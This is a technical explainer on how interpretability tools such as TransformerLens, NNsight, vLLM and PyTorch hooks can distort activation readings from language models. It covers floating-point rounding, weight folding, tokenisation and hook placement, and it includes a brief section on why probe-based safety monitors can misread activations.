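# How measurement tools change what we read from inside a neural network, and how to check them

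## What reading a network's internals involves, and how the reading can go wrong

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The intermediate values in that chain, usually vectors, are the network's activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, record activations while a model runs, or change them and watch what happens to the output. Programmers sometimes call this introspection. TransformerLens, an open-source library for the work, lists "hook-based introspection" among its features. Here, introspection means reading a network from the outside with software. The word can also refer to a language model answering questions about its own internal states, but those answers are output text and a separate subject.

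The values read from inside a network depend on how the software reads them. In a post whose title begins *GPT2*, a user of the Hugging Face forum tried to get the output of the 20th layer of GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer language model, for two short prompts, "Who are you?" and "What university are you in?". Hugging Face is the company whose Transformers library supplies the standard code for most open models. The user asked the library for its list of hidden states and took entry 20, and also attached a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes and receives the value that part has just computed. The two readings did not match, even though in the posted code both came from a single run of the model, with the same weights and prompts.

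The model was working correctly. The hook was attached to the last step of the MLP, a component inside the layer, while the library's list holds a running total that already includes the MLP's result. Following one token through the network helps show why the two differ.

### From one token to the next

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

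Each layer then adds to the vector twice. The attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text. It computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector, then scores each position's query against the keys at that position and all earlier ones. It turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 and adds the weighted average of the values to the position's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a few matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function in between. It processes each position separately and adds its result to that position's vector. In most current models, both steps start from a normalised (rescaled) copy of the vector.

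Write x₀ for the embedding at some position, and aₙ and mₙ for what attention and the MLP add in layer n. Then

xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + aₙ + mₙ

and after the last layer the vector is x₀ plus everything that any layer has added. This running total is the residual stream. A final normalisation and one more matrix, the unembedding, turn it into logits, one score for each item in the model's vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Under greedy decoding the model simply emits the token with the highest logit.

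In this notation, the forum user's hook returned m₂₀ and the library's list returned x₂₀. Either may be useful, but m₂₀ is only one of the 41 terms that make up x₂₀.

A tool can attach at nearly every one of these steps. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, tabulate the points for one layer of a small Qwen model: the token numbers, the residual stream at several stages, the queries, keys and values, the MLP's input and output, the final normalisation and the logits. A hook can't copy the attention scores in their setup because the scores are computed inside a fused kernel, a program that carries out several operations on the graphics processor without storing the values between them. PyTorch, the framework behind most open models, has its own hooks, but they capture only the inputs and outputs of a module, a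 named block of the model's code. The list that the forum user asked for has even less detail. It holds the output of the embedding followed by the output of each layer, according to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*.

Some tools only copy a network's internal values, while others replace them. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which presents a plug-in for the serving engine vLLM, distinguishes passive programming, which leaves the model's generation intact, from active programming, which alters the selected states. In patching, a common active experiment, the researcher replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) shows code that patches an activation from a prompt about the Colosseum into Llama-3.1-8B's run on a different prompt, which changes the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome".

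A language model generates text in two phases, described in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and keeps each layer's keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so that later tokens can attend to the prompt. During decode, it generates one token at a time. It passes the newest token through all the layers, and in each layer it compares the token's queries with the stored keys and adds the token's own keys and values to the cache. The resulting logits determine the next token.

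With a six-token prompt and a three-token reply, prefill processes all six prompt positions in one pass, and the logits at the last position give the first reply token. Each of the other two reply tokens takes one decode pass over a single position. Unless generation continues, the final token never enters the network and has no activations to record. The prompt's and reply's activations therefore come from computations of different shapes, and a tool may capture only some of these activations. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by the developers of a rival tool, counts capture during both prefill and decode as an advantage over vLLM's own extraction feature.

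The volume of data is another limit. According to vLLM, the hidden states of four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB for a sequence of 8,000 tokens, at two bytes per number. All 36 layers would take up about 2.4 GB for the same sequence.

### Why the same sum can give two answers

Computers store each of these values in a fixed number of bits. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale as a power of two, and a mantissa that holds its digits. Adding exponent bits widens the range of numbers a format can represent, and adding mantissa bits narrows the gaps between them. Three formats are common in work on language models.

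| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between neighbours from 256 to 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.00003 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.25 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 |

The 16-bit format bf16 has about the same range as fp32 but fewer digits of precision, while fp16 keeps more digits than bf16 over a much smaller range. That smaller range can make results unusable. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, had to discard every fp16 result for the model Gemma-3-4B because its activations exceeded the range fp16 can represent.

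Floating-point addition is not associative, so the order in which numbers are grouped can change the result. Suppose we add 256, 1 and 1 in bf16, rounding after every step. From left to right, 256 + 1 is 257, which bf16 cannot represent. It lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds a tie to the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is 0, which is 256. Adding the other 1 gives 256 again for the same reason, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256. If we add the two ones first, we get 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which bf16 can represent exactly.

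Real kernels usually reduce this effect by keeping the running total in fp32 and rounding to bf16 only when they store the result. The order of addition still changes the fp32 total, but by far less. If the total is near the midpoint between two adjacent bf16 numbers, that small change can determine which one it rounds to.

The order of addition changes because of how graphics processors multiply matrices. Each number in the output is a sum of thousands of products. To go faster, the kernel may split that sum among parallel workers and then combine their partial totals. Gond and colleagues explain that whether it splits the sum, and into how many parts, depends on the shape of the input. That shape depends on the batch, which is the set of requests that the engine processes together. A busy serving system fills its batches with whatever requests have just arrived, so the same prompt can go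 through different orders of addition from one run to the next, even when the model and settings stay the same.

### Four sources of error

Researchers nearly always use a reading from inside a network as evidence about something else. The reference run is the run whose behaviour they want to explain, with its own software, precision and batch size. The instrumented run is the one with recording or altering tools attached. An instrumentation artefact is a feature of the reading that comes from the tool, or from the way the model ran, and is absent from the reference run. Artefacts can arise in four ways, which need different repairs.

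The tool may run a different computation from the original model. Until version 3, TransformerLens loaded models into its own implementation, and it now describes any divergence from Hugging Face's code as "a latent source of bugs". For example, Gemma models need a scaling factor on the embeddings, and omitting it makes the activations wrong from the first layer onwards. As Dumas (2025) explains in *nnterp*, a rewritten model offers the same names and hooks for every architecture, while a wrapper around the original code keeps its exact behaviour but also its inconsistent naming.

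Some tools change a model's values deliberately. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes an option that, among other things, shifts the logits so that they average zero. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2. The differences between the logits, the probabilities and the top token stay the same, but the raw logits no longer match the original model's. The option also changes the values in the residual stream, which is useful for some analyses but must be avoided in others.

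In other cases the computation is right but the tool reads a different value from the one intended. The forum user's m₂₀ is one example, and Dumas recounts another. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a tensor (a plain array of numbers) instead of a tuple (a container with the array inside). Code that took item 0 of the output had been getting the activations for the whole batch. After the change, it got only those for the first prompt, and Python raised no error. Dumas reports silent bugs in many experiments.

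Labels can also be misleading, because two arrays with the same shape and nearly the same name can hold different quantities. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* feature saves the last layer's output without the final normalisation, whereas Hugging Face warns that some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it.

Different rounding is harder to see, because the operations and the reading point are both correct and only the precision, batch size or choice of kernel has changed. A hook can cause this by itself, since in bf16 it may force the model to store, and so round, a value that would otherwise have stayed inside a fused kernel. The resulting differences are mostly small, and small bugs look exactly like them. To tell the two apart, TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends repeating both runs in 64-bit arithmetic, which shrinks a difference due to rounding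 by about eight orders of magnitude but leaves one due to a bug about the same size.

A researcher can't always tell which of these they are looking at. Bakshi (2025), in *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*, requested bf16 when loading one copy of a model and converted another copy to bf16 after loading it. The two copies' intermediate and final outputs differed, and Bakshi could not explain why.

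Finally, the tool may read different text in two runs. Suppose the two leading candidates for the next token have logits of 12.01 and 12.02. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a rounding difference earlier in the computation can put either candidate ahead. The chosen token becomes input to the next step, so if the runs choose different tokens, they process different text from then on.

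Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then repeated them on a loaded server where the batches kept changing. The two outputs for a request commonly agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most requests had almost no further run of matching tokens. If two outputs diverge before token 400, a comparison of their activations at that token compares states from different text, even though each recording may be accurate.

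Two methods can also disagree about identical activations because they analyze them differently. The logit lens applies the model's unembedding to the residual stream of a middle layer, as though no layers remained, to find the highest-scoring tokens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) presents the tuned lens, which first puts the vector through a transformation learned for that layer. The two lenses can rank different tokens first for the same vector, and changing the hook or precision will not resolve the disagreement.

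### Why errors matter now

Deployed systems have begun to act on readings like these. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a network's activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to flag prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. They report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in the public version of Gemini. The simplest design takes the dot product of each token's activation vector with a learned vector w, averages the results over the prompt, and triggers a safeguard if the average passes a threshold. This adds little computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

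The developer trains such a probe under one configuration, but Khatri points out that the serving system may use a different batch size or precision. If rounding moves the averaged vector by δ, the score moves by w·δ, so the verdict changes only for prompts whose scores were already that close to the threshold. On three open models, Khatri found such changes very rare when the text was identical and much more common when the generated tokens had diverged. The Gemini probes read only the user's input, so they largely avoid the problem of changed text, but it can affect a monitor that reads the model's reply. A hook on the wrong vector is worse than rounding or changed text because it can shift the score on every prompt.

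## Choosing and loading the implementation to instrument

An open model comes as a file of weights and a short configuration, which several programs can turn into a running network. The choice of program determines which internal values a researcher can access and how closely those values match the reference run. Researchers can rewrite the model in a uniform form made for analysis, wrap the code that already runs it, or instrument the deployed system's serving engine.

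### Three ways to run the same weights

HookedTransformer, the original core of TransformerLens, reimplements GPT-2, Llama and dozens of other designs in a single configurable transformer program. When it loads a model, it copies the published weights into its own layout and runs its own code on them, with a hook on what TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* calls "every interesting activation".

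HookedTransformer uses the same layout for every model. Each attention step consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own queries. GPT-2's original code computes the queries, keys and values of all heads with one matrix, and other models use three, but HookedTransformer always provides a separate query matrix for each head. A script written for GPT-2 will therefore usually run on Llama if you change the model name.

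A rewrite also has its own loop over the layers, so it can start a forward pass partway through the model. For example, a researcher might want to patch the residual stream just before the last six layers of a 36-layer model, thousands of times. HookedTransformer can take the patched residual stream as input and run only those six layers for each patch.

Dumas argues against rewriting because somebody has to adapt each new architecture by hand, which he says introduces numerical mismatches with the original model. Dumas doesn't measure these mismatches, and the paper's introduction makes the weaker claim that a rewrite "may introduce subtle differences". The maintainers of TransformerLens provide better evidence. They keep a list of the mistakes that recur when they map models onto their own components, and they stopped recommending the rewrite in version 3.

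NNsight wraps the original code, so its users must know that GPT-2 keeps its layers under `model.transformer.h` and Llama under `model.model.layers`. Dumas' nnterp, which builds on NNsight, renames both to `layers`. When nnterp loads a model, it checks, among other things, that outputs have the expected shapes, attention weights sum to 1 and interventions change the output. Dumas reports that these checks caught the change from tuples to tensors in Hugging Face's library on the first day, but describes them as sanity checks that may miss subtle bugs.

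Wrapping makes some values harder to reach. To read attention weights, nnterp has to switch the model to its slower "eager" attention code, which computes the weights as a separate array. It then has to find that array by its variable name in Hugging Face's source. If a new release renames the variable, the hook can break.

TransformerLens 3 is also a wrapper. Its TransformerBridge runs Hugging Face's code, and an adapter for each architecture maps the model's modules to uniform hook names. The option to start from a middle layer now raises an error because, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* explains, Hugging Face's code controls the loop over the layers. HookedTransformer still works in version 3, but TransformerLens' *Special Cases* says it will be removed in the next major version.

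Even a wrapper can differ from the code it wraps. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* describes an adapter for the first Baichuan models that recomputes the position-encoding constants in fp32, whereas the published checkpoint stores them in bf16. TransformerLens calls this an upgrade, and the new constants are more precise, but a researcher who wants to explain the published model's behaviour needs the original bf16 ones. The bridge also loads every model in fp32 by default. The promised match with Hugging Face therefore applies to a Hugging Face model in the same precision, but many deployed models run in bf16.

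Serving engines add another implementation of the model. vLLM has its own code and kernels for each architecture, so a reading from Hugging Face's code may differ from what vLLM computed. A user of vLLM's forum found that an explanation method gave different scores under the two programs. In the thread *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, the user ran a small model, OPT-125m, in fp16 on the same GPU under both programs and compared the log-probabilities they assigned to the tokens of one prompt. The 28 pairs differed by 0.00002 to 0.0065.

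Some of that gap comes from the comparison script, which rounds Hugging Face's final log-probabilities to fp16 but leaves vLLM's unrounded. Near −14, neighbouring fp16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, and vLLM's −13.970478 rounds to exactly the −13.96875 that Hugging Face's code gave. The largest gap, 0.0065, must have another cause, because it occurs near −1.74, where fp16 numbers are only 0.001 apart. A reply in the thread attributes the differences to vLLM's implementation and kernels. The user found the differences "almost negligible" with both programs in fp32, which suggests rounding rather than a bug.

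The choice of implementation should follow from the reference run. Claims about what a deployed monitor will read require the serving engine, or at least a comparison with it. For claims about the model as published, a wrapper is the safer starting point because it reimplements much less of the arithmetic. A rewrite suits small, well-tested models and experiments that restart from a middle layer thousands of times. Much published work used HookedTransformer, and reproducing those results requires knowing how HookedTransformer changes the weights when loading them.

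### Processing that keeps the predictions and changes the activations

HookedTransformer edits the weights by default when it loads a model. TransformerBridge keeps the raw Hugging Face weights and makes the same edits only if the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. In exact arithmetic, the edits don't change the model's predictions, but they do change several of the values that a hook returns.

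Most of the edits concern layer normalisation, the rescaling step in GPT-2 and many older models. Ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, it takes a vector x and computes

x₁ = x − mean(x)

x₂ = x₁ / √mean(x₁²)

output = x₂ ⊙ w + b

where w and b are a learned scale and bias, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The next component multiplies this output by a matrix W and adds its own bias c:

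(x₂ ⊙ w + b)W + c = x₂(diag(w)W) + (bW + c)

Here diag(w)W is W with each row multiplied by the matching entry of w. A program can therefore store diag(w)W in place of W and bW + c in place of c, and drop w and b from the normalisation. TransformerLens calls this folding the layer norm. The division in x₂ has to stay because it depends on the input.

Folding makes the weights easier to interpret. Suppose a neuron's weights in W are 3 and 3, so it appears to read two coordinates equally. If w is 2 for one coordinate and 1 for the other, the neuron's effective weights are 6 and 3. TransformerLens' *Further Comments* argues that it never makes sense to treat W and w as separate objects.

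After folding, a hook on the output of the normalisation returns x₂ instead of x₂ ⊙ w + b. A probe trained on the old vector will give wrong results on the new one. The residual stream and the queries, keys and values stay the same, apart from rounding.

Centring the writing weights does change the residual stream. In GPT-2, every component that reads the stream does so through a layer normalisation, which first subtracts the mean, so the mean has no effect on later components. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as removing the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1). HookedTransformer removes that part earlier, by subtracting each row's mean from that row in every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding. It centres the biases in the same way. Every term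 in the sum x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … then has a mean of zero, and so does the total.

The residual vector (3, 1, 2) has mean 2, so its centred form is (1, −1, 0). Layer normalisation turns both vectors into about (1.22, −1.22, 0), and the rest of the model behaves identically. But a probe with weights (1, 1, 1) gives 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 on the raw vector and 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 on the centred one.

In general, a probe with weights p reads p·x from the raw stream and

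p·x − mean(x) × sum(p)

from the centred one. A probe with weights (1, −1, 0) is safe because its weights sum to zero, and it reads 2 in both cases. For other probes, the error depends on mean(x), which varies from token to token, so a new threshold won't generally repair it. The length of the vector changes too, from √14 ≈ 3.7 to √2 ≈ 1.4 in this example, which affects any study of how the residual stream grows from layer to layer.

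If a probe was trained on centred activations and receives raw ones, subtracting each vector's mean corrects the mismatch. A probe trained on raw activations has no equivalent fix when it receives centred ones, because they no longer contain the mean. In a model with layer normalisation, though, the later layers could not use any information the probe gained from the mean.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Researchers train these small networks to split an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Training SAEs*, part of the documentation for the SAELens training library, says it is often best to switch centring off. According to SAELens, the library's autoencoders also accept activations from ordinary Hugging Face hooks or NNsight. Those activations are raw, so an autoencoder trained on a centred stream would receive vectors with a component that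 was absent from its training data.

Centring doesn't work in models that use RMSNorm, such as Llama and Mistral. RMSNorm divides x by √mean(x²) without first subtracting the mean, so it turns (3, 1, 2) into about (1.39, 0.46, 0.93) but the centred version, (1, −1, 0), into about (1.22, −1.22, 0). Centring would therefore change the inputs to later layers and the model's predictions. Folding the scale still works. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, RMSNorm models need bias folding disabled, since RMSNorm has no bias, along with a related option that centres the matrices applied to the normalisation's output.

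The shift that makes the logits average zero comes from a similar edit to the output matrix. HookedTransformer subtracts the average of all the vocabulary items' output vectors from each of them, which lowers every logit at a given position by the same amount k, and the factor e⁻ᵏ cancels in the softmax:

eᶻⁱ⁻ᵏ / Σⱼ eᶻʲ⁻ᵏ = eᶻⁱ / Σⱼ eᶻʲ

This no longer holds if the model applies a nonlinear function to its logits before the softmax. Gemma 2 applies a soft cap, which replaces each logit z with 30 × tanh(z/30) to keep it between −30 and 30. Logits of 30 and 20 become about 22.8 and 17.5, a gap of 5.4. If centring first lowers both by 25, they become about 5.0 and −5.0, a gap of 9.9, and the model looks far more confident than it is. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* therefore skips centring the output matrix if the model has a logit soft cap.

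HookedTransformer also folds the value biases into the attention step's output bias. Each head's attention weights sum to 1, so a constant added to every value vector passes through the weighted average unchanged, and the program can add it once at the end. The attention step's total output stays the same, but the recorded value vectors and individual head outputs no longer include that constant.

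The same loading call can apply different edits to different models. TransformerLens skips folding for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of many MLPs. For OLMo 2, which places its normalisation after each component, it skips both folding and centring of the writing weights. In each case it logs a warning and continues. Researchers comparing residual streams across models should read those warnings, because one stream may be centred and another not.

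These edits are exact in theory, but in bf16 each folded weight is a product that the computer has to round again. For models in reduced precision, TransformerLens recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or raising the precision. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive, since a tiny error can make the routing network choose a different expert. In a TransformerLens test of Mixtral in half precision against the default model, the absolute error in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002.

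TransformerLens recommends compatibility mode for the logit lens, for splitting a logit into contributions from individual components, and for studying the length of the residual stream. The first two compare vectors with the rows or columns of the output matrix, which is misleading if the final normalisation's scale has not been folded into that matrix. TransformerLens recommends the raw weights for generating text or matching Hugging Face's logits. Enabling compatibility mode overwrites the weights, so anyone who needs both versions should load the model twice. Setting `no_processing=True` adds the old hook names without changing the weights.

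### Mistakes in copying the arithmetic

A copying mistake, unlike weight processing, changes the model's predictions. TransformerLens' debugging guide lists common mistakes and their symptoms. The maintainers wrote it for people who write bridge adapters, which involves reshaping weights and copying settings, so these mistakes can affect wrappers as well as full rewrites.

| Detail | What it controls | Symptom when it is wrong |
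|---|---|---|
| Rotary base | How fast queries and keys rotate with position | Logits wrong everywhere, though queries, keys and values are close |
| Key-value head count | Which query heads share keys and values | Attention output drifts, though queries, keys and values match |
| Embedding scale | The size of the token embeddings | Embeddings and first-layer outputs wrong |
| Logit soft cap | The range of the final scores | Logits flat or saturated at the extremes |
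| Attention soft cap | The range of the attention scores | Nearly all attention goes to the top-scoring position |
| Norm epsilon | The small constant inside the normalisation | Normalised values off by about the size of epsilon |

Rotary position encoding encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its query and key. The angle is the position multiplied by a speed that depends on a constant called the base. For a pair halfway through the vector, the speed is 1/√base, so at position 100 the angle is 1 radian with a base of 10,000 and about 0.14 radians with a base of 500,000. The model applies the rotation after computing the queries and keys, so hooks placed before it won't reveal a wrong base. A one-token prompt won't reveal it either, because the single attention weight is 1 whatever the score.

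In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and eight key-value heads, so query heads 0 to 3 all use key-value head 0. If a rewrite of the model code assigns the key-value heads in rotation instead, query head 1 uses key-value head 1. All the recorded vectors are still correct, but the model matches queries with the wrong keys and values.

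Gemma multiplies each embedding by the square root of the number of entries in the vector, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py*. For Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors have 2,304 entries, the factor is 48. If a reimplementation omits this factor, the first attention step still receives nearly the right input, because the normalisation before it rescales the vector. But the model then adds that step's output to an embedding 48 times too small. Hugging Face's current Gemma code already scales the embeddings internally, and TransformerLens warns that an adapter that also scales them would apply the factor twice.

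The guide's symptom for a missing logit soft cap is odd, because a working cap flattens large logits and leaving it out should let them grow past the limit. A more direct check is whether any logit exceeds the cap given in the model's configuration. The symptom for attention is easier to explain, because without a cap the highest score can be so far above the others that the softmax gives it almost all the weight.

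A wrong epsilon usually has little effect, because this constant only matters when the activations are very small. One exception is a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation. If epsilon is far larger than the activations, the normalisation divides by a nearly constant number and has almost no effect. Restoring the usual tiny value would switch the normalisation back on in a model trained to work without it. A code snippet under the post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* loads this model into TransformerLens and resets epsilon by hand in each layer, with the comment that TransformerLens overwrites it.

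Many of these mistakes start with a setting that never reaches the analysis code. According to TransformerLens, its components cannot access Hugging Face's configuration values unless the adapter copies them across. One is the sliding window, which limits how far back some models' attention can reach. Omitting the window has no effect on prompts shorter than the window, so a rewrite can pass every test on short prompts and still fail on long documents.

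### Giving every tool the same tokens

Two tools can run identical copies of a model on the same text and still produce different activations, because they can split the text into different tokens. One common difference is the beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker at the start of the input. TransformerLens adds it by default to any string it runs through the model, even if the model was trained without one, because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when they have no other relevant token to attend to. Hugging Face's tokeniser for GPT-2 doesn't add it. "Hello world" is therefore two tokens in Hugging Face and three in TransformerLens, and position 1 (counting from 0) holds "world" in Hugging Face and "Hello" in TransformerLens.

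TransformerBridge's functions do not handle the beginning-of-sequence marker consistently. Its ordinary forward pass adds the marker to a string, but according to the TransformerLens documentation, `generate` accepts the `prepend_bos` option and ignores it, so the model's tokeniser determines whether the marker is added. A researcher who generates a reply from a string and then records activations from the same string may therefore be studying a prompt with one more token than the model received when generating the reply. HookedTransformer's `generate` adds the marker by default, so an old script can produce different text after the upgrade to version 3 with no visible cause. TransformerLens' migration guide nevertheless lists `generate` among the functions that work identically in version 3.

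The marker belongs only at the start of the whole prompt. If a researcher tokenises the second half of a prompt separately, for example to find the position of a word, the default adds a marker in the middle and shifts every later position by one. Even without the marker, splitting a prompt can change its tokens, since "hello" with a space before it is a different token from "hello" without one. Some tokenisers, including OLMo's, also append an end-of-sequence token, which the bridge strips so that the prompt isn't marked as finished.

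When prompts of different lengths share a batch, the tool has to pad the shorter ones with dummy tokens, and the side it pads affects which activations the code reads. If one prompt has five tokens and another has three, padding on the right puts the shorter prompt's last real token at index 2 and dummy tokens at indices 3 and 4. Code that reads index −1 as the last token then returns a dummy token's activation for the shorter prompt, though the output array still has the correct shape. With padding on the left, index −1 is the last real token of both prompts.

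One HookedTransformer reference page lists right as the default padding side, whereas the newer source code uses the tokeniser's setting and falls back to right only if there is none. The bridge forces left padding when it generates text for a batch, whatever the user asks for.

Chat models also need a template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A serving engine's chat interface applies the template automatically, but a function that tokenises a plain string does not. A researcher who types a user's question straight into an analysis tool therefore runs the model on input that lacks the format used in its chat training. Applying the template by hand can duplicate the beginning-of-sequence token, since many templates already include it and the tokeniser may add another. The rules vary between models with the same architecture, so TransformerLens advises reading each model's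 own tokeniser configuration instead of relying on a related model's.

The simplest precaution is to tokenise once, with the template and settings of the reference run, and pass the same token numbers to every tool. TransformerLens adds its beginning-of-sequence marker only to strings, so it leaves token numbers unchanged. For batches, the tools also need the same attention mask, which marks which positions are padding. Saving the token numbers with the activations lets others check later which token each vector belongs to.

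## Placing hooks so that they read the intended value

A hook can return the wrong vector, or the right vector after something has overwritten it, even when two tools run the same weights on the same tokens. These errors can also affect users who never write a hook, because most interpretability frameworks are built on PyTorch's hooks, as Poupart (2025) notes in *TDHook*.

### When a hook fires and what it receives

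A PyTorch model is a tree of modules, each with a `forward` function that does its arithmetic. Code normally runs a module by calling it, as in `layer(x)`, and the call runs any hooks before and after `forward`. A pre-hook runs before `forward` and receives the inputs. A forward hook runs afterwards and receives the inputs and the output. Simplified from PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.module*, one call works like this:

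```
for hook in global_pre_hooks + module_pre_hooks:
    new = hook(module, args)
    if new is not None:
        args = new if it is a tuple, else (new,)

output = module.forward(*args)

for hook in global_hooks + module_hooks:
    new = hook(module, args, output)
    if new is not None:
        output = new
return output
```

A hook that returns nothing (`None` in Python) leaves the value in place. If a hook returns anything else, PyTorch replaces the value with it and passes the replacement to the next hook and then to the rest of the model.

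A recording hook can change the model by accident if it returns a value, because PyTorch uses that value as the module's output. Suppose the hook is `lambda m, a, out: store.setdefault("x", out)`. Python's `setdefault` stores a value only if the key is unused, and returns whatever is stored there. On the first prompt, the hook returns that prompt's own activation, which is harmless. On the second, it returns the first prompt's activation, and the model continues from that. If the prompts have the same number of tokens, the code runs without an error. Older PyTorch code, posted by a user in the forum thread *Modify output forward hooks*, raised an error whenever a forward hook returned a value.

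Pre-hooks can cause a similar problem, because the value they return replaces all the positional arguments. If the model calls `layer(x, mask)` and the pre-hook returns only a new `x`, the layer doesn't receive the mask. If the mask is optional, the layer will still run without it.

By default, hooks don't receive arguments that the caller passes by name. Hugging Face's Llama code passes the normalised vector to the attention module as `hidden_states=...`, so an ordinary pre-hook there receives an empty tuple. Registering the hook with `with_kwargs=True` supplies the named arguments too.

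Hooks fire only when code calls the module. Code that runs `layer.forward(x)` directly, or takes the module's weights and does the multiplication elsewhere, bypasses them. In *Pytorch Transformer doesn't work with register_forward_pre_hook*, a forum user attached the same hook to two modules, and the one on the attention output projection never printed anything because PyTorch's attention module passes that projection's weights to a separate function instead of calling the projection. Hooks can also fail to fire when an engine replays a CUDA graph, which is a recorded sequence of GPU operations. They can fire twice under gradient checkpointing, which recomputes activations during training to save memory.

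A hook stays attached until the user removes it. If a notebook cell registers a hook that adds a steering vector (a vector meant to push the model's behaviour in some direction), running the cell twice makes the model add the vector twice. Poupart's library avoids this by removing its hooks automatically at the end of each run.

### Order, overwriting and unfinished copies

Hooks on the same module fire in registration order, except that `prepend=True` puts a new hook at the front. A PyTorch test, which also appears in Android's *test module hooks*, registers hooks 0 to 4 in turn and prepends 1 and 4, so they fire in the order 4, 1, 0, 2, 3. Global hooks, which apply to every module in the program, fire before all of a module's own hooks, even prepended ones. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* recommends global hooks only for debugging and profiling.

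The order matters when one hook reads a value and another changes it. Here are a reading hook and two versions of a steering hook:

```
def read(module, args, out):
    saved["ref"] = out            # another name for the same memory
    saved["copy"] = out.clone()   # separate memory

def steer(module, args, out):
    return out + 2                # makes a new tensor

def steer_in_place(module, args, out):
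    out.add_(2)                   # overwrites the old tensor
```

If the module's output is 5, the results are as follows.

| Hooks, in firing order | `saved["ref"]` | `saved["copy"]` | Passed on to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read`, `steer` | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| `steer`, `read` | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| `read`, `steer_in_place` | 7 | 5 | 7 |

In the last row, the reading hook runs first, but `ref` still ends up with the altered value because both names refer to the same memory. `steer_in_place` changes the model without returning anything, so a hook that returns `None` isn't necessarily passive.

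The model's own code can also overwrite a tensor saved by reference, because inference code often reuses memory. Calling `detach()`, which separates a tensor from PyTorch's gradient records, doesn't help because the result shares the original's memory. Calling `.cpu()` copies a tensor that is on a GPU but returns the same tensor if it is already on the CPU, so a script that records correct values on a GPU server can record wrong ones on a laptop's CPU. Similarly, `.float()` copies a bf16 tensor but not an fp32 one, whereas `clone()` always makes a copy.

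A forward hook receives a module's input after `forward` has run and may have overwritten it, so cloning the input in a pre-hook is safer. Changing the input in place in a forward hook has no effect on that module's `forward`, as PyTorch's documentation notes, but it can affect the rest of the model. In Hugging Face's Llama code, the tensor that enters a layer's first normalisation is also the residual stream, to which the layer later adds its attention output. A forward hook that overwrites this tensor after the normalisation therefore changes the activations in every later layer.

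Long recordings soon have to leave the GPU. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, estimate that one kind of activation takes up about 1.97 GB in bf16 for 1,500 tokens, 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. To avoid stalling the model, a hook can start the transfer and carry on before it finishes:

```
x = out.to("cpu", non_blocking=True)
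x.norm()                      # may read memory that is not yet filled
torch.cuda.synchronize()      # wait for the GPU to finish
x.norm()                      # safe
```

Reading a value before its copy has finished may return zeros, data left over from an earlier recording, or a mixture of old and new values. This bug often disappears when someone adds a print statement or steps through the code in a debugger, because the delay gives the copy time to finish.

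The program can also reuse the GPU memory before the copy finishes if the copy runs in a separate queue of GPU work. vLLM builds its hidden-state extraction on an interface that frees memory blocks only after their transfers are complete.

### The change from tuples to tensors in transformers 4.54

Before version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, a Llama layer returned a tuple. Item 0 was the residual stream, and attention weights could follow if the user asked for them. So researchers wrote `output[0]` in their hooks, whether or not the tuple held anything else.

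In version 4.54, according to *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, a copy of the release notes, Hugging Face moved the handling of options such as `output_attentions` and `output_hidden_states` out of each model's forward code and into a shared utility. This left each layer with a single value to return, and Llama and Qwen layers began returning it as a bare tensor. None of the six breaking changes listed in the notes concerns what a layer returns.

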